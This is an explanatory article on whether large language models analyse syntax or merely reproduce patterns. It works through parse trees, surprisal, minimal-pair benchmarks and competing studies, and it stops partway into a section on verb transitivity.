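# Do large language models analyse syntax or reproduce patterns? The evidence, and what it means for grammar feedback

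## Syntactic analysis and how a language model handles a sentence

Syntactic analysis means finding how the words of a sentence group into phrases and which word depends on which. Schoolteachers, linguists and the builders of older language software do it with explicit rules and labels. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts with no such rules. By learning to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, it becomes able to write grammatical sentences and correct most common errors. It is less consistent at finding verb phrases, labelling clauses and spotting passives.

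Researchers disagree about how language models handle sentences. Some think models reproduce patterns from their training text without using the structure of the sentence. Others think models have learned grammatical structure, or have learned part of it and can use it only in some tasks. The answer matters in practice because learners and teachers already rely on models to correct, explain and keep track of grammar. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "structure", "knows" and "pattern", so these terms need some care.

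### One sentence, analysed

Take "The documents were signed by the manager".

The first step is to give each word a part of speech. "The" is a determiner, "documents" a plural noun, "by" a preposition, "manager" a singular noun, and "were" a past-tense form of "be". "Signed" is harder, because the same form is a past tense in "The manager signed the documents" and a past participle here, and you can tell which it is only from the rest of the sentence. A treebank is a collection of sentences whose structure people have annotated under a fixed scheme. The Penn Treebank, the classic example for English, has separate tags for the past tense and the past participle. Its full set has 36 part-of-speech tags, according to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini in *The Penn Treebank*.

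The words group into phrases. "The documents" and "the manager" are noun phrases, and "by the manager" is a prepositional phrase. "Were" is the passive auxiliary, the helping verb that combines with the participle "signed" to make the clause passive. The subject, "the documents", is plural, so the verb is "were" and not "was". In a passive clause, the subject is acted on, and the by-phrase, if there is one, names who or what acts. The noun phrase after "by" would be the subject of the matching active sentence. It need not be a deliberate agent. For example, Xposition, a database of prepositions and their meanings, includes "The window was broken by the hammer".

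A bracketed tree records all of this. Marcus, Kim and colleagues, in *Annotating predicate argument structure*, set out the Penn Treebank's later scheme with the sentence "The ball was thrown by Chris". Applied to the documents, the same scheme gives:

```
(S (NP-SBJ-1 The documents)
   (VP were
       (VP signed
           (NP *-1)
           (PP by
               (NP-LGS the manager)))))
```

Each pair of brackets encloses one phrase, labelled S for a clause, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase or PP for a prepositional phrase. SBJ marks the surface subject and LGS the "logical subject", here the signer. The asterisk stands for an empty place after "signed", where an active sentence would have its object, and the number 1 links that place to "the documents". Moving "the documents" back into the empty place and treating the LGS phrase as the subject gives sign(manager, documents),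 the same result as for "The manager signed the documents".

A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation. It doesn't group words into phrases. The labels below come from Universal Dependencies, a project that develops treebanks for nearly 200 languages using a shared annotation scheme.

| Word | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | documents | det (determiner) |
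| documents | signed | nsubj:pass (subject of a passive) |
| were | signed | aux:pass (passive auxiliary) |
| signed | none | root (head of the whole sentence) |
| by | manager | case (marks the noun's role) |
| the | manager | det |
| manager | signed | obl:agent (agent in a by-phrase) |

Universal Dependencies' *obl:agent* guideline recommends the last label. On the project's home page, "cat" in "The dog was chased by the cat" has the plain label *obl*. Both labels are acceptable, but a program that compares labels letter by letter would mark one of them wrong. Linguists call this kind of choice an annotation convention.

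"The documents were signed by the manager" and "The documents were signed by the deadline" have the same sequence of parts of speech, but the deadline is not the signer. In the second sentence, a Penn annotator would mark the by-phrase as an expression of time, and a dependency annotator would not label it "agent". Telling the two sentences apart takes some knowledge of what managers and deadlines are, which is one reason it is hard to test for syntax alone.

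### Two meanings of "verb phrase"

In "The manager has signed the documents", a linguist who works with nested trees calls "has signed the documents" the verb phrase, with a smaller verb phrase, "signed the documents", inside it. Many traditional grammars count only the verbs, so their verb phrase is "has signed". In the nested tree, "has signed" is not a unit, because "signed" groups with "the documents" before "has" joins them.

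Universal Dependencies does not bracket words into phrases. In *Universal Dependencies*, de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021) explain that the framework makes the content verb the head and attaches auxiliaries to it, so "has", "manager" and "documents" all depend directly on "signed". They accept that the resulting tree shows who did what to whom but does not necessarily capture how words group inside a phrase.

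The convention has changed even within one treebank. An example in Taylor and colleagues' overview shows that annotators left the auxiliary "was" outside the verb phrase in the Penn Treebank's first phase and later put it inside. In the passive sentence about the documents, "signed by the manager", "were signed by the manager" and "were signed" are therefore all defensible as the verb phrase. If a model's answer differs from the answer key, the model may have analysed the sentence incorrectly, or it may simply have followed a different convention.

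### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could follow a stretch of text. In an example from *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026), "Colorless green thoughts" is followed by "sleep" with a probability of 0.3, "are" with 0.2 and "magically" with 0.02. To write, the program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

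A neural network computes the probabilities from the text, and Futrell stresses that it is "not just an n-gram model". An n-gram model is, roughly, a table of how often short word sequences occur. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two before it. A neural network can compute far more abstract things, but whether it does so after training only on prediction is an empirical question.

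The usual measure of how unexpected a word is in its context is surprisal:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2, "sleep" in Futrell's example has a surprisal of about 1.7 bits and "magically" about 5.6. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) recounts how John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 linked a word's surprisal to the effort human readers need to understand it. Hale showed that, given a particular grammar, a word's surprisal equals the degree to which it rules out the structures that were possible before it. Surprisal is not itself a sign of parsing, though, because a parser and a table of counts could in principle arrive at the same number. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) points out that the theory does not specify the representations or procedures behind the prediction.

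The logarithm of a whole sentence's probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

log P(sentence) = Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

This sum makes minimal pairs useful. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not. The researcher computes the probability of each, and the model passes if the acceptable sentence has the higher probability. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built *BLiMP* from 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, including "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". They kept the two sentences in each pair equal in length and let them differ in at most one vocabulary item, because length and word choice also affect the probability.

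The controls matter because a sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. In one of Futrell's examples, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". Some of that ratio may have nothing to do with agreement, since "keys" and "key" are not equally likely after "The". Futrell uses many different sentences so that such differences average out. Another remedy is to adjust the score. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, a set of minimal pairs for Romanian, use the syntactic log-odds ratio, which takes the sentence's log probability, subtracts the log probability expected from word frequency alone, and divides by the number of tokens.

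Researchers compare pairs of sentences, rather than look for a probability below which sentences are ungrammatical, because a sentence's probability reflects both how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the wording follows the grammar (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*). For example, people rarely talk about several moons, so GPT-2 assigns a higher surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". In a well-made pair, the message stays nearly constant, so the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. Hu and colleagues found that the two models they tested in English, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When they pooled all the sentences, probability separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical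 poorly, scoring at most 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect.

A model with only this training is a base model. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Many assistants also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model predicts its answer from text that includes those steps, so it can tag the words and find the participle before deciding whether a clause is passive.

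*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) had to leave ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of its experiments because OpenAI's interface did not give token probabilities for chat models, which have had this extra training. Minimal-pair scores therefore tend to come from small or openly available models, which a learner is unlikely to consult.

### Three questions that people run together

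"Does the model know syntax?" can mean at least three things.

- Does its use of language respect structure? Minimal pairs test this.
- Do its internal states encode structure? These states are the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each token, and researchers examine them with probes, small models that they train to read off a grammatical property.
- Can it state an analysis when someone asks? This is a metalinguistic task, one that involves saying something about language.

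People can use a grammatical form without being able to describe it. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) mentions five-year-olds, who form regular plurals easily but do not know what a noun is.

The same can happen with a model, as an example from Hu and Levy shows. A researcher can give a model the sentence opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compare its probabilities for "is" and "are". If "are" is more probable, the prediction agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". The researcher can also quote the same opening in a question and ask the model which word will probably come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give identical probabilities both times. Hu and Levy made comparisons of this kind on six models (three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) and found that the two methods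 did not agree. Comparing probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking. When asked about pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the models that did better than chance did better still when they saw both sentences together than when they saw one at a time.

So a model can choose "are" and still give a wrong answer about the sentence. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The models they tested are old, and they note that a model may correct such errors if it reasons in writing first, but their argument does not depend on the models' age.

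A model can also recite a rule that it doesn't follow. Training text includes grammar books, so a model could explain that a verb agrees with the head of its subject and then, a paragraph later, write "The keys to the cabinet is". A model's predictions may also fail to use information in its internal states. For example, a probe might find "plural" in the state for "keys" even though the model goes on to predict "is".

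### What "reproducing patterns" can mean

"Pattern" is at least as slippery as "know". Suppose a model writes "The documents were signed by the manager".

The model may have copied the sentence, or a long piece of it, from its training text, which requires no grasp of the passive.

The model may instead have relied on how often words occur together. The sentence as a whole is new, but "were signed" and "signed by the" are common sequences, and each word is likely given the few before it. N-gram models use only this kind of information, so they are a useful baseline. On the Romanian pairs, where guessing would give 50%, Popa and colleagues' trigram models scored 55 to 62%, small neural networks trained on the same text scored 65 to 77%, and people scored 96%. Warstadt and colleagues' English 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, scored 61.2% overall. It did well (79.5%)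 on irregular forms such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle", where the neighbouring words are enough to identify the correct form, but worse than chance (36.9%) on ellipsis. A score somewhat above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a model analyses structure, and it matters a good deal which pairs the model gets right.

The remaining possibility is that the model has applied an abstract pattern: a noun phrase, a form of "be", a participle and a by-phrase, in which the first noun phrase names the thing acted on. This pattern would work even for a verb that never appeared in the passive in the model's training data, or for an invented one, as in "The documents were blicked by the manager". The model learned the pattern from examples, but it is also what a grammarian means by a rule, and applying it requires the model to sort words into classes and track each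 phrase's role. Matching patterns of this kind therefore does not rule out analysing syntax.

The clear alternatives to syntactic analysis are copying and relying on frequency, but some cases fall between these and analysis. A syntactic template, which is a frequent sequence of parts of speech, is abstract because it ignores the particular words. But it is still only a sequence, and a model that relied on the template alone would treat "the manager" and "the deadline" alike.

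## The case that models only reproduce patterns

Some linguists and cognitive scientists think that elaborate forms of copying and frequency account for everything a language model does with grammar. The best-known statement of this view is *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), a New York Times essay that calls such a program "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". The essay argues that a child unconsciously builds a grammar from very little data, and that this grammar limits which languages the child can learn. It argues that a program that deals only in probabilities has no such limits and would learn a humanly impossible language as easily as a possible one.

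Chomsky and his co-authors give the example "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers take this to mean that nobody can reason with John, but the essay's authors thought a model might take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people. Dropping "an apple" from "John ate an apple" leaves "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. By analogy, dropping "Bill" from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" should mean that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other. This analogy is reasonable if you compare only the strings of words, but it is wrong because it ignores how the sentence is built. The essay reports no test of whether models make this mistake.

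Dentella, Günther and colleagues, including Elliot Murphy, Evelina Leivada and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wrote in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) that models "can predict some of the fossilized patterns found in training texts". They compared a model to a painter who can reproduce a face from photographs without knowing the person. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues extended the criticism to OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They accept that a clever enough system could recover some syntax from text, but say that someone has to show that it has. This position is weaker than Chomsky's and leaves the question to experiments.

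### The argument, step by step

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the words that actually come next.
2. A model can find likely words without working out the structure of the sentence.
3. A model that worked this way would be uneven across constructions and would waver when no answer was much likelier than the others. Models are uneven, and they do waver.
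4. Grammar books and worked analyses are in the training text, so a model can repeat a correct analysis without having worked it out.

If all this is right, nothing that models do with grammar obliges us to suppose that they analyse it.

Training rewards a base model for predicting the next word, but does not determine how the model does it. A network that has to predict the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" will do better if it keeps track of the subject, so training on prediction may indirectly reward learning syntactic structure.

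A model can predict likely words to some degree without analysing structure. Using only a table of five-word sequences, Warstadt and colleagues identified the grammatical sentence in 61% of English pairs. It doesn't follow that neural networks, which succeed much more often, work the same way.

The studies below measured unevenness and wavering, but the cause of each is hard to infer from the results. A model that had learned half of English grammar would also be uneven, and so would one that had learned the grammar but misinterpreted the question.

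The point about textbook analyses is the hardest to check, because companies seldom publish their training text. The Penn Treebank's guidelines include a tree for "The ball was thrown by Chris", so drawing the right tree for that sentence is weak evidence that a model can analyse syntax. A sentence that nobody has analysed in print is a better test.

The dispute over whether models analyse syntax is often confused with a separate one over whether they are theories of human language. Müller (2025) argues in *Large Language Models* that they are not theories of language, but accepts research finding that they encode which words depend on which.

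### Asking models whether a sentence is grammatical

The most cited evidence for the pattern view is now dated. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) reasoned that anyone who has learned a rule should recognise violations of it every time. They tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT on 80 English sentences. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, which produced 2,400 answers.

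The sentences covered eight constructions, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Some were familiar, such as agreement with a distracting noun nearby ("The key to the drawers are on the table"). Others were hard for anybody, such as centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another ("The letter that the clerk who the bank had hired wrote was stolen"). Without "wrote", that sentence is ungrammatical, though many readers will not notice. The remaining constructions included comparatives, the order of adjectives and of adverbs, and words like "ever" that need a negative.

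The models were right 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". Half of the sentences were grammatical, so the overall figures for each model imply how it did on each half:

| Model | Answers "yes" | Right overall | Right on grammatical sentences | Right on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | about 69% | about 49% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | about 95% | about 17% |
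| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | about 82% | about 32% |

A program that always printed "yes" would score 50%. Davinci3 was not far from being that program.

Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences by pressing one of two keys. They were well above chance on both halves, and they became more consistent as sentences were repeated, which the models did not. Dentella and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often an answer differed from the previous answer to the same sentence. They estimated this rate at between 18 and 26% across the three models, and took it as a sign that the models were not following any strategy, even a wrong one.

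That inference is doubtful. The program running a chat model normally draws each word partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model always assigns "yes" a probability of 87%. Its answer will then change from one trial to the next about 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13), which is in the range that the experimenters saw. A steady but unsure preference would therefore produce the same instability. Dentella and colleagues object that randomness should affect the wording of an answer and never its truth. That is a fair demand to make of a tool, but a model's failure to meet it is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

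The wrong answers are harder to explain away because they did not come from random draws. When the experimenters kept only the majority answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" rose to 85%. The errors also varied by construction. The models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences only for agreement, which a model can partly handle by matching the verb to a suitable noun. On grammatical centre-embedded sentences, they were at chance despite their bias towards "yes". Dentella and colleagues concluded that models cope only where word order reveals the structure. They speculated that the "yes" bias might arise because there is much more grammatical than ungrammatical text to train on.

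A larger model, GPT-4, did better. In September 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested it on four of the constructions, and it was right 80% of the time, against 76% for people. It scored 93.5% on the grammatical sentences, which implies about two thirds on the ungrammatical ones, so the bias towards "yes" had mostly gone. It still changed its answer slightly more often than people did (12.5% against 9.6%). The researchers warned that GPT-4's training data might have included the test sentences, which had been online for some months. They thought it possible but unlikely that size alone would close the remaining gap.

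### Prompts against probabilities

The main reply is that asking a model "Is this sentence grammatically correct?" is the wrong test, because the answer depends on its grasp of the term "grammatically correct" as well as its grammar. Hu and Levy found that the further a question is from plain word prediction, the less a model's answers agree with its own probabilities. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence, meaning its underlying knowledge, and its answers as performance, meaning how well it uses that knowledge in a given task.

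The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a model has no gap between what it knows and how it performs. A person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but more time doesn't help a model. This was reasonable in early 2023, but it is less so for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since they use more time by doing so. Testing a model by the probabilities it assigns to sentences doesn't always produce a higher score than asking it directly. In a small trial in Mandarin Chinese, Hu and Levy found that GPT-3.5 picked the better sentence of a pair about 80% of the time when asked and 60% by probability.

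In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) then turned each of the 80 sentences into a minimal pair and compared the probabilities the models gave the two versions. The models scored at or near the ceiling on every construction except centre embedding, where people had scored only 47.1%. The difference in surprisal also correlated with how many people accepted a sentence (−0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3).

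They also questioned the answer key. It marks singular "themselves" as an error, which many English speakers would dispute. It also marks sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong, but 43% of participants accepted them. Finally, they noticed that people had pressed one of two keys while the models had answered freely. When the models were given the same instructions as people, all but davinci2 lost their "yes" bias. Davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

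In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that over half of the sentences in the new test had not been in the original, and that no human had judged them in pairs. They also considered some of the scoring generous. One model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", was counted as right because "C" stood for "correct". Their main objection was that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so judging it shouldn't require a second sentence. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find sorted 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as the original questions had.

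The complaint about scoring is fair. The cut-off argument is much weaker, because total surprisal grows with every word. If the ungrammatical sentence in each of ten pairs has 6 bits more surprisal than its partner, the model ranks all ten pairs correctly. But if the pairs also get longer, so that each has 40 bits more surprisal than the one before, the best single cut-off sorts only 11 of the 20 sentences correctly, or 55%, because the long grammatical sentences have more surprisal than the short ungrammatical ones. A model can therefore score near 60% with a cut-off and still rank every pair correctly. Hu and colleagues showed in 2025, with their sentences about moons, that a sentence's content also affects its surprisal.

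So even davinci3, which output "yes" for nearly everything, gave lower probabilities to most of the ungrammatical versions. This rules out the claim that such models are insensitive to the violations, but it does not show how they detect them. For some constructions, a good table of word sequences might also detect them.

In their GPT-4 paper, Dentella and colleagues also objected that a probability, unlike an answer, is a number that a researcher has to interpret rather than language. For a learner who asks whether a sentence is correct, the answer is what counts. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against the opposite mistake of overlooking side conditions that can make a model fail at something it can do.

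### Who deceived whom

To avoid the objection about prompts, the group that wrote of fossilized patterns dropped the word "grammatical" and asked about meaning. In a typical item, respondents read that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. The verbs are common and there are no pronouns or negatives, but respondents had to connect a passive clause with its active counterpart. Seven models answered each of the 40 items three times at any length and three times in one word. The group tested most of the models in December 2023. It also put the same questions to 400 people.

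Taken together, the models did not reliably beat chance, but their accuracy varied widely. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon were right 66% of the time, and ChatGPT-3.5, Mixtral, Bard and Gemini did no better than chance. The share of items on which a model gave the same answer all three times ranged from 66% (Bard) to 83% (Falcon). The original participants were right about 90% of the time, and 51 of them made no mistakes.

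Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, retested the items and found them less simple than claimed. In 40% of them, the question is about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people tend to return. If Alice was kissed by Mary, was Mary kissed? The answer key has "no", but both people and the weaker models did worse on these items than on the rest. Of 120 new participants, those who could look back at the statement scored 85.2%, and those who could not scored 73.0%. Goldberg and colleagues preferred the 73.0% figure because they considered that test more natural, and GPT-4 scored above it. A model can use the whole text when it answers, though, so 85.2% looks like the fairer comparison, and GPT-4 scored slightly below that.

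Two of their other results matter more for the pattern view. Llama-2-70B, which scored in the middle of the group when questioned, gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item. A model from OpenAI's o1 family, which reasons in writing before it answers, got every item right. So a model trained first on prediction can do what these questions require.

They also looked at some sentences that had been used as prominent examples of model failure. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until you try to say what it means. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had accepted it, and so, on average, did the new participants. People agreed with the models' judgements on five of seven such sentences. When GPT-4o was given similar sentences and told to judge them as a professional linguist would, it matched the official labels on five of the seven. The published version,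 *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), reports that some reasoning models also come close to the experts' labels when given this kind of instruction. Published comparisons on the full set of 80 judgement sentences appear to include no model later than GPT-4.

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) had linguists adapt the comprehension items into 11 more languages, and tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 against 40 native speakers of each language. In English, people scored 94%, Grok-3 91%, GPT-4o 82% and DeepSeek-V3 75%. In Japanese, people scored 98% and the models between 51% and 59%. The models had to answer in one word, so they couldn't write out intermediate steps as o1 does, and these figures probably understate what models can now do.

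The results don't fit a simple frequency account well. English dominates the training text of most models, yet all three did better in Spanish, where they scored between 91 and 94%. Moskvina and colleagues suspect that the way models split words into tokens suits some languages better than others. The amount of text does seem to matter for languages not written in the Latin alphabet, because the number of speakers, a rough proxy for it, made far more difference for them than for Latin-alphabet languages.

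Language models are not always inconsistent. Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine of the twelve languages and equally consistent in the other three. But models still waver when the questions are hard enough. On the deliberately difficult grammar items of *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, a model's best and worst of three runs typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice the difference expected by chance. The least consistent models included the recent Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V3.2.

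### What the view predicts

If models only reproduce patterns, they should make more errors on sentences with rarer words. A model might recognise the passive in "The documents were signed by the manager" but miss it in "The ledgers were countersigned by the bursar", although the structure is the same. A large difference in accuracy between common and rare wording would be hard to explain if the model were applying a rule, but a small one would not prove much, since people are also slower and less accurate with rare words.

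If models only reproduce patterns, they should fail outright on rare or new wording, because there is little to imitate. Invented verbs like "blicked" are the cleanest test, since only the form of the sentence shows who did the blicking. Another test is a familiar sequence of words with an unfamiliar structure, which the pattern view predicts a model will give the familiar reading. In Chomsky's example, "John is too stubborn to talk to", the model would wrongly take John to be the one doing the talking.

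The last prediction is that skill in using a construction should not carry over to analysing it, because a model learns to write passives from ordinary prose and to label them from grammar books, with nothing connecting the two. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and Mahowald (2025) looked for such a connection in 21 openly available models. They compared each model's answers about sentences with its own probabilities and with those of a nearly identical model, and found no sign that the answers matched its own probabilities better. The pattern view predicts this result, but people are not good at reporting their own grammar either. Stronger evidence would be a model that labelled the standard textbook sentences correctly but failed on new sentences with the same structure, even though it could easily write such sentences itself.

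## The case that models learn grammatical structure, in whole or in part

Other linguists agree with Chomsky that language models learn by predicting text, but conclude that this training leads them to learn grammar. They reason that most of the sentences a model has to predict are new, and the easiest way to predict new sentences well is to know the grammar behind them. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this structural view. Futrell and Mahowald think that models have learned a good deal of real grammar, but not that models replace linguistic theory. They trace the evidence back to 2016, when Tal Linzen and colleagues found the beginnings of subject-verb agreement in early neural networks.

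### Why prediction might reward grammar

The argument is about compression. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an example from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. As a decimal, 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating for ever. Anyone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without calculating the digits before it.

Learning grammar would similarly reduce how much a model has to store. Suppose a language has 10,000 nouns. A model that stored the right verb separately for every subject like "The keys to the cabinet" would need 100 million entries. For subjects like "The keys to the cabinet in the hall", it would need a trillion. A model that kept track of the first noun would only need to know which nouns are plural.

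A large network might have room to memorise an enormous table anyway. But in the late 2010s, researchers found that as networks grow, their errors on new data fall, then rise, and then fall again once the networks are well past the size at which they could memorise all their training data. Statisticians had expected networks that large to memorise the training data and then fail on new data. Futrell and Mahowald's explanation is that a big network can represent the bad solutions, but training tends to lead it to simpler ones.

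However, what is simple for a network may not match a grammarian's idea of simplicity. Futrell and Mahowald describe preferences for nearly linear functions and for links between words that are close together, and neither is a preference for syntactic trees. The compression argument is a good reason to expect some grammar in a model, but we can't use it to determine how much.

Learning from strings of words does not by itself prevent a model from representing hierarchical structure. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to 25 commentaries on their article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call the opposing argument the "String Statistics Strawman". It holds that language has hierarchical structure and the statistics of strings cannot capture hierarchy, so models that learn from strings cannot capture it either. This treats what a system learns from as a limit on what it can represent,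 but children learn from sound and end up with more than patterns of sound. A system that works with probabilities can also represent structure. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, is a set of rules for building phrases, with a probability for each rule, and it assigns probabilities to both strings and trees.

In one test of subject-verb agreement that Futrell and Mahowald report, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb the higher probability after a plural subject, but only 79% of the time after a singular one. People get 85% on this kind of task. A table of four-word sequences could not predict the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are" from its subject, because no four-word sequence contains both "keys" and "are". Still, a model that simply followed the agreement rule would do equally well with singulars and plurals.

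An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), which Futrell and Mahowald also describe, more directly tests which rule models learn. The researchers trained models on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. The text included sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never one like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Two rules fit such text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or the verb agrees with the noun just before it. On new sentences where the two rules give different answers, the models preferred the verb that agrees with the subject, even though the training text had no such sentences to copy.

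Kallini and colleagues (2024), including Futrell and Mahowald, tested Chomsky's claim that a model would learn a humanly impossible language as easily as a possible one. They scrambled English in systematic ways. In one version, a marker of agreement had to come exactly four tokens away from the verb. Models with GPT-2's design learned real English faster than any of the scrambled versions. Futrell acknowledges in his lecture that two later studies found impossible languages that seem easier to learn than real ones, and that a third questioned the controls. He concludes that the bias towards human-like languages exists but is weaker in models than in people.

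### A construction the models had never seen

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the adjective normally follows the number. The construction is rare, so it makes a good test of whether a model must have seen a construction to accept it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person might hear while growing up. They found 2,448 examples in that text, about one utterance in 5,000. They removed them all and trained new models on the rest.

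The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated above 7 out of 10. For each, Misra and Mahowald compared the correct version with four damaged ones. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The model had to score the correct version above all four. The score was the syntactic log-odds ratio that Popa and colleagues used for Romanian, calculated for the construction alone, given the words before it.

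| System | Training text | Share of sentences right |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model | Complete | about 70% |
| Neural model | Construction removed | 47% |
| Neural model | Construction replaced by "five beautiful a days" | about 43% |
| Tables of two-word and four-word sequences | Complete | 0% |

Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all four use the same correct sentence. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. This is the fairer baseline, and 47% is still far above it.

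The models trained on many examples of the word order "five beautiful a days" serve as a control. They scored only 37% when Misra and Mahowald tested them on that order. So the models were better at an English construction they had never seen than at an un-English one they had seen often.

The search that removed the examples might have missed some. A final check by hand showed that it had found 17 of 18, and the one it missed contained a typing error. In case it had missed far more, Misra and Mahowald also tested whether a few hundred leftover examples could teach a construction. They trained models on text in which they had put 300 of the examples into a scrambled order, and the results hardly changed.

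If the models had no examples, they must have learned the construction from something else. Misra and Mahowald looked for it by removing other kinds of phrase as well, and repeating the remaining text so that every model read the same amount:

- Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference.
- Removing phrases that treat a quantity as a single thing, like "a few days" and "Five miles is a long way to go", made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average.
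- Removing adjectives after "a" until numbers were equally common there also had a large effect. In the original text, adjectives were about 14.6 times as common in that position.
- Removing the same amount of text at random did much less damage than either of the last two.

These removals mattered less when the models had seen the construction itself. Misra and Mahowald also split the original examples into a half with a wide range of words and a half with a narrow range, and models generally did better after training on the varied half.

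In the experiment, the models gave a high score to a construction that was absent from their training text, so they could not have copied it in the ordinary sense. This result also helps answer the complaint that a model is only a model of its training text. *Modelling Language* (2024) responds to that complaint by contrasting a language model, which is meant to generalise from its source, with a JPEG image, which is meant to reproduce it.

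Frequency still explains some of the result. The removals mostly did not affect the tables of four-word sequences, but the change in what follows "a" affected them strongly. Part of the models' preference for "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" could therefore arise simply because adjectives often follow "a". The link with "a few days" is harder to dismiss, but a model could use it by applying a flexible template of word classes, without building a syntactic tree.

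But a template of word classes alone would treat "blue" and "beautiful" alike. People reject "a blue five pencils" because blueness belongs to each pencil, not to the five together. The models also favoured acceptable phrases over ones like this, even when their training data contained no examples of the construction. Misra and Mahowald tested only which forms the models favoured, not whether the models understood them. They describe the result as an existence proof and say it is compatible both with theories built on whole constructions and with theories that derive one structure from another.

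Other researchers have used the same method on more common grammatical constructions, including the passive. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study grammatical generalisation. These functions estimate how much particular training texts affected a model's behaviour, so researchers don't have to retrain the model each time.

### Which verbs can take an object

You can say "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball", but although you can say "The man laughed", you can't say "Someone laughed the man". You have to say "Someone made the man laugh" instead. How acceptable a verb sounds in sentences like "Someone rolled the ball" is a matter of degree, and linguists have found it hard to predict. In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) asked whether a model could predict it.

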